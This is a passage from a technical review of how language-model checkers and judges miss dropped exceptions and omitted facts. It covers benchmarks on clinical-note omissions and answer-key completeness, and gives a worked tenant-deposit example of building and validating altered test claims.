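On a scale from 0 to 100, the exceptions in the models' rules matched the human version far better than the conditions did:

| Model and extra steps | Passages for which the model produced a rule (per cent) | Match on exceptions | Match on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93.0 | 91.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, with checking and repair | 94.4 | 92.8 | 43.2 |
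| GPT-5-mini, with checking, repair and merging of duplicates | 88.7 | 85.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.8 | 87.2 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checking and repair | 80.3 | 78.9 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checking, repair and merging of duplicates | 81.7 | 78.9 | 27.7 |

These scores don't show that models rarely lose exceptions. In every row, the match on exceptions is only 1 to 3 points below the share of passages for which the model produced any rule at all, probably because most rules have no exception and two empty fields count as a perfect match. The researchers don't explain how they scored empty fields. The data format in their appendix adds to the doubt, because it has no field for exceptions and doesn't allow extra fields, although the text describes such a field.

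Suppose 10 out of 100 rules have an exception. If empty fields count as matches, a system that deletes all ten exceptions will score 90%. The score should therefore cover only rules that have an exception in the source, with a separate count of exceptions the system invented.

Datla and colleagues list dropped qualifiers and nested exceptions as recurring problems but don't say how common they were. One cause is that a rule and its exception may be in different places. When the researchers gave the model one sentence at a time, it produced incomplete rules wherever the meaning depended on nearby text, so they switched to whole paragraphs. This helps only if the exception is in the same paragraph as the rule. A tester could put the deposit rule's exception, "unless the tenant owes rent", in the same sentence, the next sentence or a later section, and compare the results.

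The researchers also used a logic program to find contradictions between rules. Such a program will usually miss a dropped exception, because a rule such as "a landlord must return every deposit within 30 days" is consistent on its own. The problem appears only when someone compares the rule with its source.

### Checking only the most prominent condition

Making that comparison is a checker's job. Liu and colleagues argue that models often do it by a shortcut. Suppose that a claim asserts conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $c^*$ be the most prominent one, which the source addresses most directly. With $E$ for the source and $\models$ for "supports", the two procedures are:

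$$\text{Full check: accept if and only if } E \models c_i \text{ for every } i.$$
$$\text{Shortcut: accept if and only if } E \models c^*.$$

Without its exception, the deposit claim still gives the right deadline, so the shortcut accepts it. The full check rejects it, because the claim now wrongly implies that the deadline applies to every tenant.

Ordinary benchmarks can't separate the two procedures, because their false claims usually contain an error in the most prominent part, such as a wrong number. Both procedures reject "45 days". The new claims that Liu and colleagues wrote, with the error in a less prominent part, do separate them. On clinical trials, the results included, in per cent:

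| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 91.1 | 84.7 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 |

Some of the new claims about clinical trials leave out a qualifier, which is very close to dropping an exception. Others shift the population or confuse two groups of patients. The researchers give no separate scores for these edits, so the table doesn't show how often the models overlooked a missing qualifier.

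One of the trials was open only to Japanese women. The false claim about it is that women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The corresponding true claim is that patients *must have* this cancer and a tumour of this size to take part. It also omits the restriction to Japanese women, but it remains true because a list of necessary conditions can be incomplete without being false. A missing restriction makes a claim false only if the claim implies that the remaining conditions are enough. For example, "A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days" implies that holding a deposit is enough to create the duty.

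### Why checkers miss the condition

A checker might overlook a condition because it doesn't find the relevant sentence or because it doesn't connect that sentence with the claim. To tell which, Liu and colleagues gave the models increasingly detailed notes with the source. A list of relevant facts did not consistently help. Notes on how the facts fit together helped somewhat, and notes that also stated the conclusion brought performance close to its maximum on clinical trials and tables, though not on charts. This suggests that models mainly struggle to combine the facts, although notes that state the conclusion leave them little to work out.

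Stricter instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more of the new false claims, but also more true ones. Gemini was told either to accept a claim only if the source supported every part, or to split the claim into parts and check each one. Even with the strictest instructions, it did worse on the new false claims than on ordinary ones. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar examples also mainly made it reject more claims of every kind. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem with the spacecraft law, where the prompt that reduced false rejections increased false acceptances.

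Liu and colleagues also argue that models from different companies differ in how readily they accept a claim, not in how well they reason, but their results don't fully support this. On claims about charts, GPT-5-mini accepted slightly more of the true claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash (78 compared with 76 per cent) and also rejected more of the new false ones (73 compared with 61 per cent). A difference in strictness alone would have raised one figure and lowered the other. Familiarity with its own style probably doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's advantage. It had written the false claims, but its score rose when Gemini reworded a sample of the chart claims.

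The clinical trial example also states its error openly, in the words "regardless of". Most of the altered conditions that Demir and Canbaz used in their legal claims did the same, and models caught nearly all of them. A tester can measure how much such a phrase helps by giving a checker two versions of the deposit claim in separate conversations:

| Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, whether or not the tenant owes rent. | Contradicted |
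| A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days. | Contradicted |

Only the longer claim mentions rent. A checker that rejects it and accepts the shorter one can detect a contradiction when the claim mentions the exception, but doesn't search the source for exceptions the claim leaves out.

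## Leaving out categories and facts

A support check, which looks for each part of an answer in the source, will pass the deposit rule without its mobile homes, because the remaining text is still true. An omission check works in the opposite direction. It takes each required element $r_j$ and looks for it in the answer $A$:

$$\text{Omission check: } A \models r_j \text{ for every } j.$$

Someone therefore has to decide which elements are required.

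### Complete and illustrative lists

Like "only", the words "all of" present a list as complete, while "such as" and "for example" present it as illustrative. This applies to the source as well as the answer. Suppose that State A's statute covers either "only flats, houses and mobile homes" or "dwellings such as flats, houses and mobile homes":

| Claim | Verdict if the statute's list is complete | Verdict if the statute's list is illustrative |
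|---|---|---|
| The rule covers only flats and houses. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The rule covers only flats, houses and mobile homes. | Supported | Not established |
| The rule covers houseboats. | Contradicted | Not established |
| The rule covers homes such as flats. | Supported | Supported |
| The rule covers flats and houses. | Supported, with a flag that mobile homes are missing | Supported, with a flag that mobile homes are missing |

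The last claim doesn't show whether its list is complete, so people's reading of it depends on the question. Most people would take "flats and houses" as the full list if the question were "Which types of home does the rule cover?", but not if it were "Can you give me two examples?", which the same words answer fully. A test of omissions should therefore ask for every type of home, to make clear that the answer has to be complete.

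The tester can then count what is missing and what is extra. If $R$ is the set of required elements and $A$ is now the set of elements in the answer,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

"Flats and houses" has a recall of 2/3, a precision of 1 and an F1 score of 0.80. An answer that names all three types but adds houseboats, tents and hotel rooms has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/2 and an F1 score of 0.67. Measuring recall alone would reward a model for listing as many types of dwelling as possible. If the statute's list is only illustrative, precision is unreliable too, because houseboats may well be covered.

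### Finding missing lines with both texts in view

Omissions should be easiest to find when a model can compare the complete text with the shortened one. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 items, which consist of poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve all of them, but the models often failed. Their F1 scores, in per cent, included:

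| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |

These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

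Three of the models also had to find lines added to the poems and code. Their average F1 score was about 96 per cent for added lines and 39 per cent for missing ones. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and the prompt told the models to look for Harry Potter characters. A model could therefore find most of the added lines without consulting the original.

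Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of the text as it processes each word. The model can attend to an added line but not to a deleted one. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. The average score rose from 67 to 83 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper's headline gain of 35.7 per cent is a relative increase, averaged over two kinds of marker. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker shows where to look, which would help a human reader too. Markers also can't solve the problem, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

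Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues think a model can recite several consecutive missing lines more easily than it can find isolated gaps. An omission check on the deposit rule has to find just one missing category.

### Removing one fact from a doctor's note

Most checkers have to compare a source with an answer that rewords and rearranges it. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, produce many such answers. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors in these notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined whether LLM judges can detect such omissions.

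Sebastian Fox, the lead author, is affiliated with Composo, where the team carried out the study. The authors declare that they build evaluation tools commercially and designed the pipeline they recommend, and that one of the judges they tested comes from their own production system. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all of the judgements.

The researchers first needed complete notes, so that they could remove one fact and know that nothing else was missing. By the strict standard of the study's model auditor, all 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections differed from their transcripts in some important way, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note. The researchers therefore had a language model extract the facts from each transcript, had three model critics audit the list, and corrected the notes to match. Even then, 17 of the 98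 corrected notes failed the strictest check.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy leaves out a fact, and in the other 202 it adds or changes something.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. In the latest round of construction, only 71 of the researchers' 126 attempts passed a check by models from different developers. Most of the rest failed because the note still stated the fact somewhere else or no longer read naturally. Of the 1,791 facts located in the clean notes, 32 per cent appeared in more than one place. Similarly, if a web page about the deposit rule lists mobile homes at the top and later explains how to serve notice on the owner of a mobile home, deleting them from the list leaves the later mention in place.

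Fox and colleagues also built pairs in which part of the fact remains, because a benchmark with only complete removals would over-represent facts that notes state once. The 293 omissions they used for evaluation consist of 150 complete removals, 86 where a fragment remains and 57 where the note restates the fact elsewhere.

### Scoring pairs and single notes

The researchers scored judges in two ways. Paired discrimination measures whether a judge gives the flawed note a lower score $s$ than its clean twin, with ties counting half:

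$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}}).$$

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. One design ranked 27 per cent of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same score in another 63 per cent, so its result was $0.27 + 0.63/2 \approx 0.585$.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. The second measure therefore consists of two figures that need to be read together: the share of flawed notes that the judge flags and the share of clean notes that it flags by mistake.

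The eight designs came from three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers. Four of the designs illustrate the results:

| What the judge checked, and how | Discrimination: added or altered content | Discrimination: omissions | Flawed notes flagged: omissions (per cent) | Clean notes flagged (per cent) |
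|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Across all eight designs, discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Asking a yes-or-no question about completeness helps less than it seems to, because the judge also flagged almost a third of the clean notes (last column).

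Unsurprisingly, a judge told to check only for support misses omissions, but even an explicit question about completeness helped little. Composo's production judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of omissions flagged from 16 to 13 per cent, and telling the judge to report omissions raised the share to 26 per cent. In all three versions, 12 per cent of the judgements on clean notes were false alarms.

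All these results come from one GPT-family model without reasoning. When the researchers ran two of the designs on a Gemini model, discrimination on omissions was 0.55 and 0.68, still far below the 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content. But one design flagged about 20 per cent of the notes with omissions and less than 4 per cent of the clean ones, a result no design achieved on the GPT model. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so reasoning may explain its advantage.

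### From one open question to many closed ones

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that replaces the open question with many closed ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
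3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any fact with the grade "critical" is absent.

For the deposit rule, the first step would produce separate entries for flats, houses, mobile homes, the deadline and the exception for arrears. The third step would show that the shortened answer leaves out mobile homes.

The second method arose by accident. The researchers had used an optimisation program to rewrite a judge's prompt, and the winning version told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. At first this barely worked, because the judge had no reasoning and only 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) for its answer. With high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens, it became the better detector:

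| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged (per cent) | 24.6 | 36.9 |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged (per cent) | 39.7 | 58.9 |
| Clean notes that it flagged (per cent) | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Cost per note (US dollars) | 0.45 | 0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

The detection figures for the single prompt use the majority verdict of three runs. The single prompt also raised slightly more false alarms, flagging seven clean notes out of 112 compared with the pipeline's three. The pipeline names what is missing, so a doctor can check one fact instead of rereading the whole note.

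To see which part of the method helps, the researchers compared several versions on a smaller set of 131 omissions:

| Version | Discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole note | 0.570 |
| The same, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| The same, with both | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. A judge that has the list but gives a single score can still overlook a fact or give it too little weight. Averaging separate verdicts also gives a missing fact too little weight. One missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes the average, so clean notes contained on average 95.3 per cent of the facts on the pipeline's list and flawed notes 92.9 per cent. Flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6 per cent of the omissions in this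 set, while a threshold on the average detected 7.6 per cent with the same number of false alarms.

A tester needs a support check as well as the pipeline. The pipeline's discrimination on added or altered content was 0.661, lower than that of any of the eight designs, because an invented finding doesn't reduce the number of required facts in the note.

The test may also be circular, because the pipeline lists facts from the transcript in much the same way as the researchers did when they built the benchmark. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts reached 0.817 on omissions, which is some evidence that the approach works more generally. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician did not know which had given which verdict, but was one of the authors.

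The results on real notes raise a bigger doubt. Among 261 notes from three commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52 per cent of those with a confirmed omission and 22 per cent of those without a confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85 and 44 per cent respectively. Some of the flagged notes without a confirmed error may contain real omissions that the earlier review missed, but anyone adopting either method would need to set new thresholds for their own material. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32 per cent of the notes with omissions and 5 per cent of the others.

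### Facts that appear twice

Neither method could detect an omission when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate as for clean notes. A presence check searches the whole note for the fact, so a second mention is enough for the note to pass.

That conclusion is arguably correct. Fox and colleagues respond that in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving mention is under a different heading. In one note, an important finding has been removed from the examination section, although the doctor's conclusion still refers to it. Someone who reads only the examination section would assume the doctor found nothing unusual. But in 37 of the 61 pairs, the fact is still in the assessment and plan, where a reader has a good chance of seeing it.

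The answer key can specify where a fact has to appear, which determines whether a mention elsewhere counts. A passing reference to mobile homes further down isn't enough if they must be in the answer's list of covered homes, but if they can appear anywhere, the checker is right not to report an omission. Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately but have not tested this.

### Writing the list of required elements

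An omission check can't find a category that its own list lacks. If the answer key for the deposit rule contains only flats and houses, an answer that misleads by leaving out mobile homes gets full marks, and one that correctly includes them may lose marks for precision. Many developers now ask language models to write answer keys, so *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how complete such keys are.

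In one experiment, a model saw 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fitted the rule or judged each word separately. A program could determine the right answer, so there was no doubt about the key. The F1 scores included:

| Model | Judging each word | Listing all that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 |
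| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without reasoning | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 |

A model that lists the words in one pass has to decide what to include and when to stop. Reasoning lets it test the words one at a time first, and the gap almost disappears. Writing the rule as a short program also works. Three Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored at least 0.978 this way, but below 0.5 when they wrote the list themselves.

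These solutions require a rule that generates the list. A statute's list of dwellings may have no such rule, and neither does a list of synonyms, which Chen and colleagues also tested. Qwen2.5 72B found 58 per cent of the synonyms in the dictionary WordNet, and the 3B model found 23 per cent. But only 13 per cent of the words the 72B model proposed were in WordNet. Some of the others may be synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the model's precision could be higher. WordNet is in effect an illustrative list, and a tester who treats it as complete will mark some correct answers wrong.

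Asking a model to review the finished answer key does not help much. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Part of that difference comes from how readily models report each kind of error, even in correct keys. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rates for the word rules were 30 per cent for wrong entries and 9 per cent for missing ones, and the 9 per cent is not clearly different from zero. For synonyms, models reported omissions in complete keys more often than they caught planted ones.

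Data from a deployed system support the same conclusion. Among 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered other errors in the model-written keys by ten to one. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because it relies on a judge's verdicts rather than a key known to be correct.

Fox and colleagues had much more success with lists that a model extracted from a text. For 27 consultations, the model's lists contained 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down. But the model's lists were much longer, with an average of 42 required facts compared with 24 in the human lists. For 7 of 30 consultations, the human lists lacked a total of 13 facts that the model had found and classed as essential.

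Language models reviewing a list notice wrong entries more easily than missing ones, so it makes sense to start with a list that is too long and shorten it. For the deposit rule, a model could extract every category from the statute, and a person could compare the result with a list they made independently and delete what isn't required.

### Deciding which omissions matter

A required element can be vital or trivial, and models disagree about which is which. When two models graded the same 171 possible errors in clinical notes without written criteria, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric that poses three questions in order:

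1. Would a competent reader do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a risk for later? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it make the record substantially worse? If so, it is supporting, and otherwise it is peripheral.

With the rubric, two models from different developers reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items. The models and items differed from those used before, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. An independent clinician also applied the rubric to 12 findings from a related study. Nine of the clinician's grades matched the original rubric grades, and the other three were one grade away.

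Suppose that State A's source also gives tenants two years to sue for the deposit, and includes the section number of the statute and the date of the vote on it. For a tenant in a mobile home who asks how the rule works, the grades might be:

| Missing from the answer | Likely consequence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile homes | The tenant never asks for the deposit back | Critical |
| The two-year limit | The tenant waits too long and loses the right to sue | Critical |
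| The section number | The tenant has more trouble citing the law | Supporting |
| The date of the vote | None | Peripheral |

Mobile homes matter little if the tenant lives in a flat, so the tester has to grade the importance of each element for a particular reader and question.

A rubric can also lead a model to rate too many omissions as critical. One model rated 51 per cent of a set of facts as critical without the rubric and 64 per cent with it. The study's physician blindly regraded ten facts that had caused the pipeline to flag a note, and rated only one as critical. After seeing more context, the physician rated six as critical and considered all ten clinically important.

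The main objection to omission checks is that a good summary has to leave things out. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can omit facts from the transcript and still be good. A check that demands too many facts can therefore flag good notes. When their pipeline also flagged missing supporting facts, it detected 59 per cent of the omissions but flagged 36 per cent of the clean notes. The cruder fact-listing method, which checked about 62 facts per consultation, flagged almost every clean note.

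So the list of required elements should depend on what the user asked for. An answer to "List every type of home the rule covers" must include all three types. An answer to "How long does my landlord have to return the deposit on my flat?" must include the deadline and the exception for arrears, but it can leave out mobile homes. To test whether the checker can tell short answers from misleading ones, the battery should also include shortened answers that omit only peripheral facts, such as the date of the vote. The checker should not flag these.

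## Writing altered claims and checking that they are valid tests

An altered claim is a fair test only if the tester has changed exactly one thing and knows the correct verdict on the result. Both are easy to get wrong, as shown by the rejected questions in the Seoul study of negation and the failed attempts to remove facts from clinical notes. A system can lose marks for judging a faulty item correctly.

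### From a source passage to a stored record

The following steps reduce that risk:

1. Choose a source passage that settles the claim without outside knowledge, and save its exact wording and the dates for which it applies.
2. Extract one claim and check every part of it against the passage.
3. Record the claim's place, period, exceptions and categories.
4. Apply one alteration from a fixed list, and save the words removed and the words added.
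5. Write the expected verdict for the original and for the altered copy, each with a reason from the source.
6. Add a control edit.
7. Ask someone who hasn't seen the expected verdicts to judge every copy against the source. If they disagree with the key, repair or discard the item.
8. Store the whole record, along with any rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them.

A complete record for an exception drop might look like this:

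| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | Deposit-07 |
| Source passage | A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent. This section covers flats, houses and mobile homes. |
| In force | From 1 January 2025, with no end date |
| Original claim | In State A, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. |
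| Place | State A |
| Period | From 1 January 2025 |
| Exceptions | The tenant owes rent |
| Categories | Flats, houses, mobile homes |
| Alteration | Exception drop |
| Words removed | "unless the tenant owes rent" |
| Words added | None |
| Altered claim | In State A, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. |
| Expected verdicts | Original: supported. Altered: contradicted. |
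| Reason | Under the source, a landlord whose tenant owes rent has no such duty. |
| Control edit | Since the start of 2025, landlords in State A have had to give deposits back within 30 days, except where the tenant is behind with the rent; flats, houses and mobile homes all fall under the rule. (Supported) |
| Matched deletion | In State A, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. (Supported) |
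| Question for an answering model | A tenant in State A moved out in March 2025 and owes rent. Does the landlord have to return the deposit within 30 days? (No) |
| Written by | A template |
| Checked by | Two people, separately, without the key |
| Outcome | Accepted |

The matched deletion removes almost as many words as dropping the exception does, but it leaves the claim true. It shows whether a checker reacts to the missing exception or just to a shorter sentence.

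If a tester saves the exact words that changed, nobody has to compare the two texts afterwards. For this reason, the program that alters texts in *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of how language models judge summaries, also returns lists of the original and new words. To insert several errors into one long document, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) starts with the change nearest the end, so that the saved positions of the earlier ones stay correct.

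### Templates, people and language models

A template is the safest way to make simple alterations. If it has slots for the place, date and deadline, a program can change State A to State B and leave everything else the same. Programs can also make some control edits. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that adds typing errors or changes capital letters, and has an option that returns the text unchanged. A tester can run the unchanged copy several times to see how often a system's verdict varies without any edit.

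But templates produce repetitive sentences, and a program can't detect when a rule of grammar has changed the logic, as with the claim about Warlpiri verbs. Experts can avoid such mistakes but are slow and expensive. A common compromise is to have a language model write the alterations and have people check them.

In *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o altered texts using 17 kinds of edit, from spelling mistakes to negation. A program discarded altered texts that differed from the original by more characters than expected. Crowd workers then checked the rest in two stages for four of the six tasks.

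In the first stage, the workers decided whether GPT-4o had made the requested edit and whether the text was still fluent. The share of edits they accepted ranged from 50 per cent for replacing a simple word with a derived one (such as "killed" with "assassinated") to 93 per cent for a casual style. For negation, it was 73 per cent.

In the second stage, workers chose the correct label for the altered text without knowing the original label. Negation changed the label in 53 per cent of items about whether a review was positive, 49 per cent of those about whom a pronoun referred to, and 41 per cent of those about contradictions in a dialogue. Changing every label in the answer key would therefore have made it wrong for about half the items. Labels often stayed the same partly because the negations included "seldom" and double negatives such as "not unafraid", and partly because negating a sentence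 often doesn't affect whom "he" refers to.

When a negation changes the answer, the answer key has to change too. In one school maths problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team. The task is to find how many students are not on the team, and the answer is 17. If the problem is altered so that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, the answer is 7.

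The crowd workers cost €7,233 for about 6,800 accepted items, or slightly more than €1 per item. Legal claims would cost more because the reviewers would have to read a statute.

Otmakhova and colleagues also rejected items that workers could not label. In one maths problem, GPT-4o had replaced "blue birds" with the invented "sprat birds", so nobody could tell whether to count them among the blue birds. In a battery with three verdicts, reviewers need one option for a clear claim that the source doesn't settle and another for a claim that makes no sense. The first is a valid item with the verdict "not established", and the second should be removed.

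### What causes false alarms

LLMORPH, the tool Cho and colleagues built for their metamorphic tests, used ordinary code to make the edits for 15 relations and a language model, Hermes 2, for the other 21. People did not check the altered texts beforehand, which helps to explain why so many of the failures were false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, put the share of failures that were false alarms at 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task.

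The most common cause was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. For example, a request to misspell a word turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and the test still required the same answer.

Most of the other false alarms arose when a program compared two free-form answers. It often treated "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as different answers, which accounted for 31 per cent of the false alarms in question answering. When asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and the program would count this as a failure. The task in which models chose one of three fixed labels had no such false alarms. The deposit example also avoids them because it uses three fixed verdicts, so the quality of the edits matters most.

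Repeating a test does not reveal a bad edit. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times, 46 per cent of the false alarms caused by a faulty edit failed in all ten runs, compared with 21 per cent of the genuine faults. So if a system gets an item wrong every time, the edit is worth checking again.

The tests also missed errors. In about 27 per cent of tests, the expected relation held even though the model's answer to the original was wrong. The record therefore needs an expected verdict for both copies. LLMORPH records both inputs, both responses, whether the relation held, and whether the item met any conditions attached to that relation. If the alteration changes a date in the deposit rule, one condition could be that both dates fall within the same version of the law.

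### A closed menu and five gates

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) produced false claims by altering the source before a model answered from it, rather than by editing the claims. They took 300 questions from GaRAGe, a collection with supporting passages and answers written by people. For each question, a language model changed one fact in every passage that mentioned it. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages, and the same three models judged each answer against the original passages.

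One question was about the basketball player Caitlin Clark's effect on attendance. The original passages gave an increase of 48 per cent, while the altered passages gave 35 per cent. A model that faithfully reported 35 per cent produced a fluent sentence that was false according to the original source.

The model that made the changes had to choose from a fixed list. It swapped a person, organisation or other entity in 103 records, changed a number in 64 and changed a cause in 46. Only 59 records had a change of date, place or negation, and the list had no option for exceptions or omissions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has a longer list of 19 edits, including negation, outdated information and overgeneralisation, the last of which is closest to dropping an exception. About 40 per cent of its claims are unaltered, which helps to detect judges that reject too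 much, but some claims have more than one alteration. A tester who needs separate results for each kind of alteration should set the number of items of each kind in advance, since Selvam and Ghosh got only four changes of ranking.

A record had to pass five gates to count towards their main results. Applied to a version of the deposit rule in which the deadline becomes 45 days, the gates would catch these mistakes:

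| Gate | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Type validity | The new value is of the same kind and fits the grammar. | The deadline becomes "45 euros". |
| Answer causality | A faithful answer would change. | The question asks only which homes the rule covers. |
| Global consistency | Every altered passage supports the new value and none supports the old one. | A second passage still gives 30 days. |
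| No leakage | The old value and anything that reveals it have gone. | An example says that a tenancy ended on 1 January and the landlord had until 31 January. |
| Contradiction | The original source supports the old claim and contradicts the new one. | The new claim is that landlords must return deposits "within 45 days", which is still true if they have only 30. |

A language model checked the records, and a program searched for leaked values. Of the 300 records, 275 passed all five gates. One failed record said that "seventeen" of Ethereum's 19 upgrades had affected the cryptocurrency's price, where the original said two. The 300 records had already been selected from three models' proposals, so the 92 per cent pass rate probably overstates how often a first draft is valid.

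The consistency gate matters because a source can state the same claim more than once. In 192 of the records, the model had to change more than one passage, and in one case it changed 14. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) sets similar conditions: the altered text must support only the new answer, the original must not support that answer, and every repetition of the changed claim must change too.

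The gates did not guarantee that the planted error reached the answer. In the validated records, about half the answers gave the false value as fact, and the evaluating model classed about a quarter as unrelated or failed. Some answers in that quarter left out the altered fact, which suggests that the answer causality gate was too lenient. Testers using this method therefore have to check each answer for the error before asking a judge about it.

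### Comparing judges on the same answer

Selvam and Ghosh wanted to know whether judges overlook errors made by their own model. The share of planted errors that each judge caught, in per cent, was:

| Judge | In GPT-5.4's answers | In Grok 4.3's answers | In Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

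A fair comparison of judges has to use the same answer for every judge. In the first row, GPT-5.4 caught the fewest errors in its own answers, which could mean it is lenient towards itself. But Grok also caught the fewest errors in those answers, so the errors may just be harder to spot.

Let $Y_{j,a}$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. For an answer written by model $g$, Selvam and Ghosh calculate

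$$\Delta_a = Y_{g,a} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq g} Y_{j,a}.$$

Suppose GPT-5.4 wrongly gives the deposit deadline as 45 days. If it then accepts its own answer, $\Delta_a$ is −1 when Grok and Gemini both flag the answer and −0.5 when only one of them does. Across all the answers with a planted error, the mean $\Delta_a$ was −0.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.7 to +1.7). This is good evidence that judges are not, in general, much more lenient towards their own model's answers, though they may be slightly more lenient.

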